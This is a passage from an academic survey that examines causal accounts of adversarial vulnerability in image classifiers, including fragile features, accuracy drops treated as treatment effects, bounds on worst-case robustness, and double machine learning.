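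Other papers have reused these ideas. Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, make style a common cause of the image and the prediction, although the style of a photograph can reach a fixed network's prediction only through the pixels. Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, describe $Y$ as the predicted label and then draw it as a cause of the image. A prediction cannot cause the image it comes from. (Their classifier models how each class generates images, so they evidently need the true label there, and the slip may be only one of wording.)

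| | What $Y$ stands for | How the irrelevant factor relates to $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | The prediction | A hidden pattern causes both the image and $Y$ |
| Hua and colleagues | The prediction | Style causes both the image and $Y$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | The label | Style is independent of $Y$ until the image is known |
| Zhao and colleagues | The "predicted label" | $Y$ and the other factors are separate causes of the image |

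Tang et al. and Zhang et al. reach the same conclusion from incompatible graphs. The irrelevant factor predicts the label by itself in only one of them. In a workshop review, *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, Vares and Johnson (2025) repeat the conclusion of *CausalAdv* but don't test it further.

### Fragile features that predict the label

The best support for the conclusion comes from outside the causal literature. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, they define a feature as a function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

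$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Fragile features ("non-robust" in the paper) meet the first condition and fail the second for every positive $\gamma$.

In their main experiment, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled, such as an airplane labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with their correct labels. When the new classes were chosen at random, the network classified 63.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

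A second version relabeled all images of a given class as the same wrong class. The visible content now consistently matched the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would fail on normal photographs. Accuracy on these photographs was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried information that also holds for unperturbed photographs.

The fixed version matters because robust features may account for some of the accuracy in the random version. A perturbation can add a faint trace of these features, and Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that they could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the fixed version partly to rule this out.

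These results fit Tang and colleagues' graph better than the *CausalAdv* graph. A fragile feature is useful by itself, without conditioning on the image. In *CausalAdv*, anything that depends only on style is independent of the label, so a useful feature must depend on content, and calling such a feature spurious would be odd.

Fragile and spurious are different properties. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are artefacts of a dataset from fragile features that are entangled with robust ones. A faint texture in a cat's fur, for example, could be fragile and still come from the cat. Tang and colleagues object that Ilyas and colleagues' account is circular, because it uses adversarial examples to identify the features that are supposed to explain them. But their own account has a similar weakness. In an appendix, they limit the hidden pattern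 $C$ to fragile patterns, which excludes objects such as the keyboard that often appears next to a monitor, since no small perturbation could add or remove a keyboard. This restriction makes it partly true by definition that attacks exploit $C$.

Some evidence also suggests that fragile features are useful mainly for one kind of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) scored features on four ways of learning from images, including standard training on labels, and took the worst of the four scores. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the fragile ones 0.307. Ilyas and colleagues' measure, which considers only training on labels, had given them nearly equal scores of 0.854 and 0.823. This makes the fragile features look more like shortcuts for a particular task, though a shortcut may still be a real effect of what the picture shows.

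### Adversarial examples without spurious features

If reliance on spurious correlations were the sole origin of vulnerability, networks trained on a dataset without them should be robust. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built such a dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The inputs are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the label is the sphere the point lies on. The label depends only on distance from the centre, and the inputs have no background, texture or style that could correlate with it.

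"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network on 50 million points to classify which of two concentric spheres each point came from. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. An attack then moved points along their own sphere, which cannot change the true label, and found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

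A simpler network shows how this can happen. It computes a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$, where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the point after a rotation, and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 weights lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, most of the weights were outside this range, but the network again made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point's length is spread over all the coordinates, so weights that are too high and too low average out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards coordinates whose weights are outside the range.

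With 50 million training points, all the weights of the simpler network fell within the range and the adversarial examples disappeared. More data of the same kind does not remove the bias from confounding, so the estimate in the drug example would have stayed at +8. One could also call chance patterns in a finite sample spurious correlations, but neither causal graph describes them.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this dataset. If it classifies a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the limit is $2.33/22.4$, or about 0.10. Even a small error rate therefore puts an error near almost every point, whatever the classifier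 relies on.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that a modest sample is enough to build a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Connecting all points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore links the inner points to one another and leaves the outer ones isolated. This means the data don't make vulnerability unavoidable, but it doesn't support the spurious-correlation account, because it implies that the vulnerability comes from how standard networks learn.

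Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gave a counterexample on CIFAR-10. He changed PGD so that each step pushed one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, on the correct class. With a budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. It fooled a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. He then repeated the version of the mislabelled-images experiment in which each image is given the label of the class after its own. A network trained on ordinary PGD images classified 23.7% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 2.5% for one trained on the new images, so the second network learned nothing useful about the true classes from these perturbations.

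These figures also show that a prediction can still have a confounder when the network varies. In a pool of many networks, each attacked with images made specially for it, the weights influence both the image and the prediction. About 98.6% of the images fool the network they are paired with, but only about 0.8% succeed if the same images are given to networks picked at random. Observing an image and setting it therefore give very different success rates. The difference comes from the weights, which neither Tang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues treat as the confounder, and it disappears once the network is fixed.

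Nakkiran's second example is a set of images that are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels flipped. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule is robust to changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A standard network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed under changes of 0.01. To fit the flipped labels, the network had to separate nearly identical images, which put decision boundaries close to every image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

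Engstrom and colleagues accepted both examples. They said they had never claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that useful fragile features exist and are at least partly responsible, so fixing bugs will not be enough. They added that networks trained on the black and white squares are robust if there is no label noise or overfitting. This defends their own claim well, but not the stronger claim in the causal papers that adversarial examples have a single origin.

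### How often attacks use features

The remaining disagreement is about what proportion of perturbations exploit a quirk of one network, which Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call a bug. To measure this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they trained four more networks for each attacked one, from different random starting weights, and compared the four networks' average output on the original and perturbed images. They divided the difference by the typical difference in output between unperturbed images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed the other networks' output about as much as replacing the image with one from the other class would. A value near 0 means that the perturbation exploited a bug.

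The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.10.

| Perturbation budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks on the ordinary network used features that other networks share, while more than a third of those on the adversarially trained network were bugs. Any single explanation of vulnerability will therefore fit one of these networks better than the other. The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds. But a separate test supports the division. When they applied the random flips, crops and colour changes used in training to images made by Nakkiran's method,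 85.7% went back to the correct class, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD images.

They also tested whether fragile features can be removed from the data, as a confounder might be. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they rebuilt the training images to match the internal features of an adversarially trained network, then trained an ordinary network on them. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network, and over 90% of the successful attacks on it scored above 0.10. The new network had apparently learned fragile features from images meant to contain only robust ones, which fits the view that robust and fragile features are entangled.

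None of this shows that the features are spurious. The score depends on whether other networks react to a perturbation, and they would react the same way whether it changed the background or the animal's fur.

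## The average effect on accuracy and the worst-case effect

Anyone who has the classifier can count how many images a perturbation makes it get wrong, whatever the perturbation exploits. The average effect over images is the simplest causal measure of vulnerability, and it equals the difference between clean and robust accuracy. It is harder to determine what this difference implies about a classifier and how close a known attack comes to the worst possible one.

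### The accuracy drop as a treatment effect

With correctness as the outcome, image $i$ has two potential outcomes,

$$C_i(0) = \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i\}, \qquad C_i(1) = \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x_i + \delta_i) = y_i\}.$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class for image $x$, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that a stated attack computes for image $i$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The effect on one image is $C_i(1) - C_i(0)$. The mean of $C(0)$ is the clean accuracy and the mean of $C(1)$ is the accuracy under attack, so the average treatment effect is

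$$\mathbb{E}[C(1) - C(0)] = \text{robust accuracy} - \text{clean accuracy}.$$

The average effect on accuracy is normally negative. Researchers often report it with the sign reversed, as the accuracy drop, without using causal terms. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), for example, tabulates the average loss of accuracy that various attacks cause when the attacker computes the perturbations on a substitute network.

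The effect on a single image can be −1 (the attack causes an error), 0 (it doesn't change whether the classification is correct) or +1 (it corrects an error). Some treatments do correct errors. For example, a universal perturbation that pushes most images towards one class will correct some misclassified images of that class. But the zero perturbation lies within every budget, so an attacker who is free to choose it can leave misclassified images unchanged, and every individual effect is then 0 or −1.

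AutoAttack's standard program follows this rule, attacking only the images that the classifier labels correctly and counting the rest as errors. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, put the same rule into their definition of robust accuracy. An image counts only if the classifier labels it correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. (Some PGD programs perturb every image, including those already misclassified. Few of these should end up correct, since PGD pushes away from the right class, but for such programs the rule is only approximately true.)

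### Necessity, sufficiency and the attack success rate

The individual effects connect the accuracy drop to three quantities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 1999 for questions of blame, such as whether a drug caused a particular illness. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out when data can reveal them. With the attack as the treatment and an error as the event, they are:

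- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the probability that the classifier errs on an image with the attack and would not err without it.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS), which is the probability that the attack would cause an error on an image that the classifier labels correctly when nobody attacks it.
- The probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that the classifier would have been right without the attack, given that it errs under attack.

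For people, even a perfect randomised trial does not settle these. Suppose 40% of people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 10% of those not exposed. Perhaps the chemical made 30% ill and protected nobody. Or perhaps it made 40% ill and protected the 10% who would otherwise have fallen ill. Both stories give the same trial results, so all one can say is that the PNS lies between 30% and 40%. In general, writing $p_1$ for the risk with exposure and $p_0$ for the risk without it, Tian and Pearl give the bounds

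$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; \text{PNS} \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0).$$

The bounds collapse to a single value under an assumption that epidemiologists call "no prevention", meaning that exposure never helps anybody. If there is also no confounding, then

$$\text{PNS} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}, \qquad \text{PN} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

For a classifier, $p_0$ is the error rate on clean images and $p_1$ is the error rate under attack. The PNS is therefore the accuracy drop. Dividing the drop by clean accuracy gives the PS, the attack's success rate on images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The PN is the share of errors under attack that the attack caused.

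An attacker who can leave images unchanged makes "no prevention" true by construction, whereas in medicine somebody has to defend it as an assumption. Confounding is also not a problem, because the classifier is fixed. Even for a treatment that sometimes helps, such as a fixed pattern, the bounds are unnecessary. Tian and Pearl remark that nobody can observe the joint event in the PNS, but with a classifier one can count the images that go from right to wrong. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causes at work to tighten the bounds, a step that a fixed classifier does not require.

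Pearl's definitions show that three easily confused ratios measure different things, but researchers could already compute every number the definitions yield.

### Two classifiers ranked in opposite orders

Lee and colleagues published clean and AutoAttack accuracy for many CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. Two of these networks are useful to compare. WideResNet-28-10 is a large network trained with ordinary adversarial training (AT). VGG-16 is an older and simpler design, trained here with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images. Both results date from 2023, and stronger networks now exist.

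| | WideResNet-28-10, AT | VGG-16, AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 86.7% | 77.2% |
| Robust accuracy | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy drop (PNS) | 35.5 points | 26.2 points |
| Attack success rate (PS) | 40.9% | 33.9% |
| Share of errors under attack that it caused (PN) | 72.7% | 53.5% |

WideResNet's robust accuracy is higher than VGG-16's by only 20 images out of 10,000, which is well within sampling error, so the two models are about equal on this measure. VGG-16 is clearly less vulnerable when measured by the accuracy drop, and its attack success rate is also lower.

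But a user would have little reason to choose VGG-16. If a share $q$ of incoming images has been attacked, the expected accuracy is clean accuracy minus $q$ times the drop, which is $86.7 - 35.5q$ for WideResNet and $77.2 - 26.2q$ for VGG-16. WideResNet has the higher expected accuracy for every $q$ from 0 to 1, even though its average drop is larger. The drop is larger because WideResNet's clean accuracy is 9.5 points higher and it loses nearly all of that advantage under attack.

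The PN is higher for WideResNet for the same reason. It makes few errors without an attack, so the attack causes most of the errors it makes under attack. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant liable if exposure more than doubled the risk, since the PN is then above one half. AutoAttack multiplies WideResNet's error rate by 3.7 and VGG-16's by 2.1, so both increases exceed that threshold, though VGG-16's only barely does.

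The extreme case is a classifier that outputs "cat" for every image, which gives it 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. No perturbation of any size can change its output, so its accuracy drop and attack success rate are both zero. Brau and colleagues warn that a proof of robustness shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

Real networks can show this to a lesser degree. Among the defended CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compared, the lowest clean accuracy is about 44.7%, which is 54.77 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%. An attack can therefore lower that network's accuracy by at most about 44.7 points, compared with 99.5 points for the best ordinary classifier.

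The average treatment effect is still correct here, because the attack has no effect on the constant classifier, which gives every image the same label. But a small effect is not evidence of a good classifier. Readers also need clean accuracy, and once a paper reports accuracy both with and without the attack, the drop adds no information. The same problem arises with effects within a single class of image, where clean accuracies also differ.

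### Correctness, probability, loss and margin

Correctness is a crude outcome because it is the same whether the classifier barely gets an image right or gets it right easily. The obvious alternatives are the probability of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss and the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The scores are the numbers the network computes just before it converts them to probabilities. Classifiers can rank differently on these outcomes even when everything about the attack is known.

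Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each choose between two classes, and an attack targets both on the same two images. The attack lowers A's probability for the correct class from 0.60 to 0.01 on one image and leaves it at 0.99 on the other. It lowers B's probability for the correct class from 0.95 to 0.55 on both images.

| Outcome | Average effect on A | Average effect on B | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
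| Correctness | −0.50 | 0 | A |
| Probability of the correct class | −0.295 | −0.400 | B |
| Cross-entropy loss | +2.05 | +0.55 | A |
| Margin | −2.50 | −2.74 | B |

One confidently wrong answer can dominate the average loss, as the 0.01 does for A. The problem with the margin is that its units are arbitrary. Doubling all of B's scores changes none of its predictions but doubles the average effect on the margin to −5.49. Brau and colleagues make the related point that an ordinary network may have a much larger margin on an image than a specially constrained one and still lose it within a far smaller distance. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless one also knows how fast the scores can change.

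The most harmful perturbation also depends on which outcome is measured. Suppose a classifier with ten classes is given an image of an airplane. One perturbation might lower the probability of "airplane" to 0.30 and spread the rest evenly, about 0.08 to each other class, so the prediction is still "airplane". Another might leave "airplane" at 0.45 and raise "ship" to 0.50, which causes an error but gives a smaller loss. An attack that maximises the loss would select the first perturbation, even though it doesn't reduce accuracy. This is one reason AutoAttack uses more than one loss.

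Correctness is a suitable outcome to measure when someone will act only on the predicted class, and probability or loss is suitable when they use the classifier's confidence, for instance to decide which cases to send to a human. Correctness is also practical for comparing networks because rescaling the scores cannot change it.

### Bounding the worst case

The accuracy drop under AutoAttack is the effect of AutoAttack. A user worried about an unknown attacker wants the worst-case effect, which takes the most harmful perturbation for each image:

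$$W(\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}\Big[C(0) - \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x+\delta) = y\}\Big].$$

$W$ is hard to learn because there are so many possible perturbations, not because data are missing. A computer can produce the outcome under any single perturbation in a fraction of a second. But with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number values, which makes about $10^{3780}$ possible perturbations of a single image.

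There is probably no fast method that always finds the worst-case effect exactly. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification, which means deciding for certain whether any perturbation within the budget changes a prediction, is NP-complete for networks built from the usual components. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in all large cases. Researchers therefore bound the worst-case effect from both sides.

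The accuracy drop under any attack is only a lower bound on $W$, because a stronger attack might find more errors. Different attacks on the same network give different bounds. In Lee and colleagues' results, the WideResNet's accuracy drops by 31.3 points under a simple iterative attack, 33.3 under PGD and 35.5 under AutoAttack. Each drop is a correct measure of the average effect of its own attack.

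Even AutoAttack is not always the strongest attack. In the same results, the $CW_\infty$ attack lowered the accuracy of VGG-16 with AWP to 50.1%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 51.0%. The worst-case drop for that network is therefore at least 27.1 points, rather than the 26.2 points found with AutoAttack.

A network can also appear robust only because the attack failed, as Croce and Hein found. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives the example of defences that hide the gradients an attack needs. The usual precaution is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defence. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the method behind the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison, includes one. The method modifies a trained network so that small variations in its internal features have no effect, and the adaptive attack bypasses this modification. On a small modified network, the adaptive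 attack lowered accuracy further than PGD did, to 53.56% or 55.26% depending on the setting, but this was still higher than the unmodified network's 51.56%. For the large network at the top of the leaderboard, the published accuracies imply a worst-case drop of at least 18.3 points.

An upper bound on $W$ requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. Every one of those images survives every attack, so

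$$\text{clean} - \text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; W \;\le\; \text{clean} - \text{certified accuracy}.$$

One way to obtain a certificate is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take within the budget, then computes bounds on every number in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the class scores. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no change within the budget can make the prediction wrong.

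The ranges are often much too wide because the method does not track how the numbers depend on one another. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, then $a - a$ is always 0, but subtracting the two ranges gives anything from −1 to 1. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the method fails to certify many safe images. More exact verifiers split the problem into cases and bound each one separately, which can take a very long time.

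Another kind of certificate comes from building the network so that its scores can only change slowly. Suppose that no score can move by more than $L$ times the largest change to any pixel. ($L$ is a Lipschitz constant, after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz.) A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can lower the top score by at most $L\epsilon$ and raise its closest rival by at most $L\epsilon$, so the prediction is safe as long as

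$$\epsilon < \frac{\text{top score} - \text{second-highest score}}{2L}.$$

If $L = 1$, colour values run from 0 to 1, and the top score exceeds the next highest by 0.10, then no change of less than 0.05 per pixel can alter the prediction. This range includes the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. The calculation needs only one run of the network.

### How close the two bounds come

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, applied an attack and a verifier to the same networks, which bounds the worst-case drop from both sides. They gave a "teacher" network ordinary adversarial training, then trained a "student" of the same design to match the teacher's outputs even on attacked images and to keep its own interval bounds tight. The last column below follows from the other three.

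| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Worst-case drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 10.82 to 14.13 |
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | 16.26 to 88.67 |
| Student, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 17.00 to 17.85 |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% | 31.56 to 73.55 |

For the student at 8/255, the two bounds are less than one point apart, so they give the worst-case effect on these test images almost exactly, without any assumption about the attacker's skill.

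The upper bound is useless for the teacher. Its figure of "about 0%" means that the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds, and Melis and colleagues stopped there. This failure is not evidence that the teacher is fragile. The teacher's true worst-case drop could be close to 32 points. That is more plausible than 73 because AutoAttack has a long record as a hard test, but nobody has proved it.

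The precision comes with a loss of accuracy. At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is almost 20 points below the teacher's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is also lower. The attack reduces the student's accuracy by about 14 points less than the teacher's, again because the student's clean accuracy is lower to begin with.

Bounds on the worst-case drop are sometimes enough to show which of two models is less vulnerable. Melis and colleagues also list SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which has 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. So its worst-case drop is at most 14.45 points, while the student's is at least 17.00. SortNet is therefore less vulnerable to the worst case on this test set, and it is also more accurate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders in certified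 accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this budget.

Worst-case accuracy doesn't show whether SortNet or the teacher is ahead, however, because SortNet gets at least 40.39% right and the teacher at most 41.99%. No certified network in the comparison comes near the 75.28% that the leaderboard's best network achieves under AutoAttack. Some of that gap may be real robustness that nobody can yet prove, and some may be errors that nobody has yet found.

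### Averages over random perturbations

Not every perturbation has an attacker behind it. Camera noise and compression also change pixels, and for these an average over perturbations may be more relevant than the worst one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a comparison of training methods, define the probabilistic robustness of an image as the probability that the classifier labels it correctly after a random perturbation:

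$$\text{PR}(x, \epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x+\delta) = y\}\big].$$

The distribution $P$ describes how the perturbations arise and assigns zero probability to any outside the budget. Accuracy averaged over images and over perturbations drawn from $P$ is the mean outcome under a random treatment, and subtracting clean accuracy gives another average treatment effect. The effect on an individual image can be positive, since random noise sometimes moves a misclassified image to the correct side of a decision boundary.

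Average and worst-case accuracy can differ by almost 100 percentage points. If, for every image, one perturbation in a thousand causes an error, probabilistic robustness is 99.9% and worst-case accuracy is 0%. The average is much easier to estimate because it requires only sampling, not a search for the worst perturbation. But sampling can easily miss rare failures. If 1,000 random perturbations of an image cause no errors, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and an attacker needs only one perturbation that works.

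Robey considers a measure between the two, which tolerates errors on a small proportion of perturbations. In the two-image example with a budget of 0.6, a uniformly random shift crosses the boundary 8.3% of the time for each image, so both images count as robust at a tolerance of 10% and neither does at 5%. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the measure approaches the worst case, except that it ignores errors with zero probability under the chosen distribution.

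*PRBench* covers 229 networks on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved both probabilistic and worst-case robustness more than methods designed for random perturbations did, with little or no added overhead. The latter methods kept clean accuracy higher. A network that does well against attacks will therefore usually do well against noise too, but good results against noise are weak evidence of robustness to attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that the probabilistic measure is more practical because many applications only need the risk to stay below some threshold. That is reasonable when perturbations occur naturally, but the measure does not estimate the risk from an attacker, who does not draw perturbations from $P$.

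Random noise can nevertheless provide a worst-case guarantee, though for a different classifier. A technique called randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the outputs. The averaged classifier changes slowly enough for a certificate. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, interpret the average as $P(y \mid do(x))$, which requires treating the added noise as if it were the confounder. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two leading classes have average probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the prediction is safe within a distance of

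$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is 0.32. $R$ is a straight-line distance over all the pixels together, and a perturbation that moves every colour value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so the guarantee would not cover the usual budget. The averages are estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

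### An average treatment effect for text classifiers

An average effect on accuracy need not measure vulnerability at all. In their study of text classifiers, Zhang and colleagues used one to measure how easily a model learns to recognise a perturbation, such as typing errors or letters replaced by digits. They proceeded as follows:

1. Give every text a random label, 0 or 1, unrelated to its content.
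2. Perturb texts labelled 1, each with a chosen probability, and leave those labelled 0 alone.
3. Train a model to predict the random labels, for which the perturbation is the only useful clue.
4. Take test texts labelled 1 and subtract the model's accuracy on the original versions from its accuracy on the perturbed ones.

If a model has learned to detect the perturbation perfectly, it outputs 1 for every perturbed text and 0 for every original. Its accuracy on these texts goes from 0% to 100%, an effect of +1. A model that has learned nothing is right about half the time on both versions, so the effect is 0. A large effect here means the perturbation raises accuracy, whereas an attack lowers it.

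The experiment uses random labels to prevent confounding during training. If the researchers had kept the real labels and perturbed only negative film reviews, the model could have used the negative words as well as the typing errors, and the experiment could not have separated their effects.

Zhang and colleagues measured robustness separately, as accuracy on perturbed texts minus accuracy on the originals for a model trained normally on the real task. This difference is also an average treatment effect, although they used the causal term only for learnability. Across four models, eight perturbations and three datasets, perturbations that a model learned to recognise more easily also tended to reduce its accuracy more. This correlation between two causal effects does not establish that ease of learning causes the loss. The perturbations were chosen without reference to the model, so the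 result is evidence about ordinary noise, and it is still unclear whether the same pattern holds for attacks.

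## The causal parameter of adversarial double machine learning

Lee and colleagues noticed that robust accuracy differs widely between classes of image, so they wanted a measure of vulnerability that was finer than an error count and that training could reduce. They call this measure the causal parameter, θ. Their method, adversarial double machine learning (ADML), is based on double machine learning, which economists and epidemiologists use to estimate treatment effects. Whether θ measures vulnerability depends on how much of the original method still applies to image classifiers.

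### Double machine learning

In the drug example, adjusting for age meant comparing people within two age groups. With hundreds of recorded facts about each patient, almost every group would contain one person. Double machine learning replaces the groups with predictions. Its standard setting is the partially linear model:

$$Y = f(X) + \theta T + U, \qquad T = g(X) + V.$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $T$ is the treatment and $X$ is everything on record about the patient. The noise term $V$ averages zero for any given $X$, and the noise term $U$ averages zero for any given $X$ and $T$. The functions $f$ and $g$ can have any shape, but θ, the effect of one more unit of treatment, is the same number for everybody.

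Learning $f$ with a flexible program, subtracting it from $Y$ and attributing the rest to the treatment gives a biased estimate of θ, as Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) showed in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. Flexible learners avoid fitting noise by pulling their predictions towards something simpler, which makes the predictions systematically wrong. Because the treatment also depends on $X$, part of that error ends up in the estimate of θ. In one simulation, the estimate was badly biased even though the random forest (an average of many decision trees) only had to learn a smooth function of a few variables.

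Their remedy is to run two auxiliary regressions, one predicting the outcome from $X$ and the other predicting the treatment from $X$. Write $\hat\ell(X)$ for the predicted outcome and $\hat V = T - \hat g(X)$ for the part of the treatment that the prediction misses. The estimate is the slope of one set of leftovers on the other:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \hat V_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat\ell(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \hat V_i^2}.$$

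In the drug example, both regressions are averages within each age group. Among older patients, 80% took the drug and the mean blood pressure was 152. Among younger patients, 20% took it and the mean was 128.

| | Treatment minus prediction | Blood pressure minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Older, took the drug (80 people) | 0.2 | −2 |
| Older, did not (20 people) | −0.8 | 8 |
| Younger, took the drug (20 people) | 0.8 | −8 |
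| Younger, did not (80 people) | −0.2 | 2 |

Each number in the last column is −10 times the number before it, so the slope is −10, the drug's true effect.

Suppose the regressions pull their predictions towards the overall average, so that they are too low for older patients and too high for younger ones. The next table compares double machine learning with the one-sided approach, which subtracts the predicted blood pressure of an untreated patient of the same age from each treated patient's reading and averages the differences.

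| Error in predicted blood pressure | Error in predicted share taking the drug | One-sided estimate | Double estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.10 | −7.6 | −7.1 |
| 2 points | 0.05 | −8.8 | −9.2 |
| 1 point | 0.025 | −9.4 | −9.8 |
| 4 points | none | −7.6 | −10.0 |

With the largest errors, the double estimate is slightly worse than the one-sided estimate. But each time the errors halve, the one-sided estimate gets twice as close to −10, while the double estimate gets about four times as close. If the regression that predicts who takes the drug is exactly right, errors in the other regression do no harm. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality, which means that a small error in an auxiliary prediction affects the estimate only through its square or its product with another error.

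Orthogonality isn't enough if the program learns its predictions from the same patients it uses to estimate θ. A flexible learner partly memorises each patient's noise, so the residuals contain too little of it. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the data in half, learning the predictions on one half and estimating θ on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates.

In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026) showed how much cross-fitting can matter in a simulation with 1,000 observations, a true effect of zero and 200 candidate instrumental variables. They used boosted decision trees to predict the treatment. Without cross-fitting, the average estimate was 0.37, and the 95% confidence interval never contained the true value in 1,000 repetitions. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02 and the interval contained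 the true value 95.9% of the time.

### What the method needs

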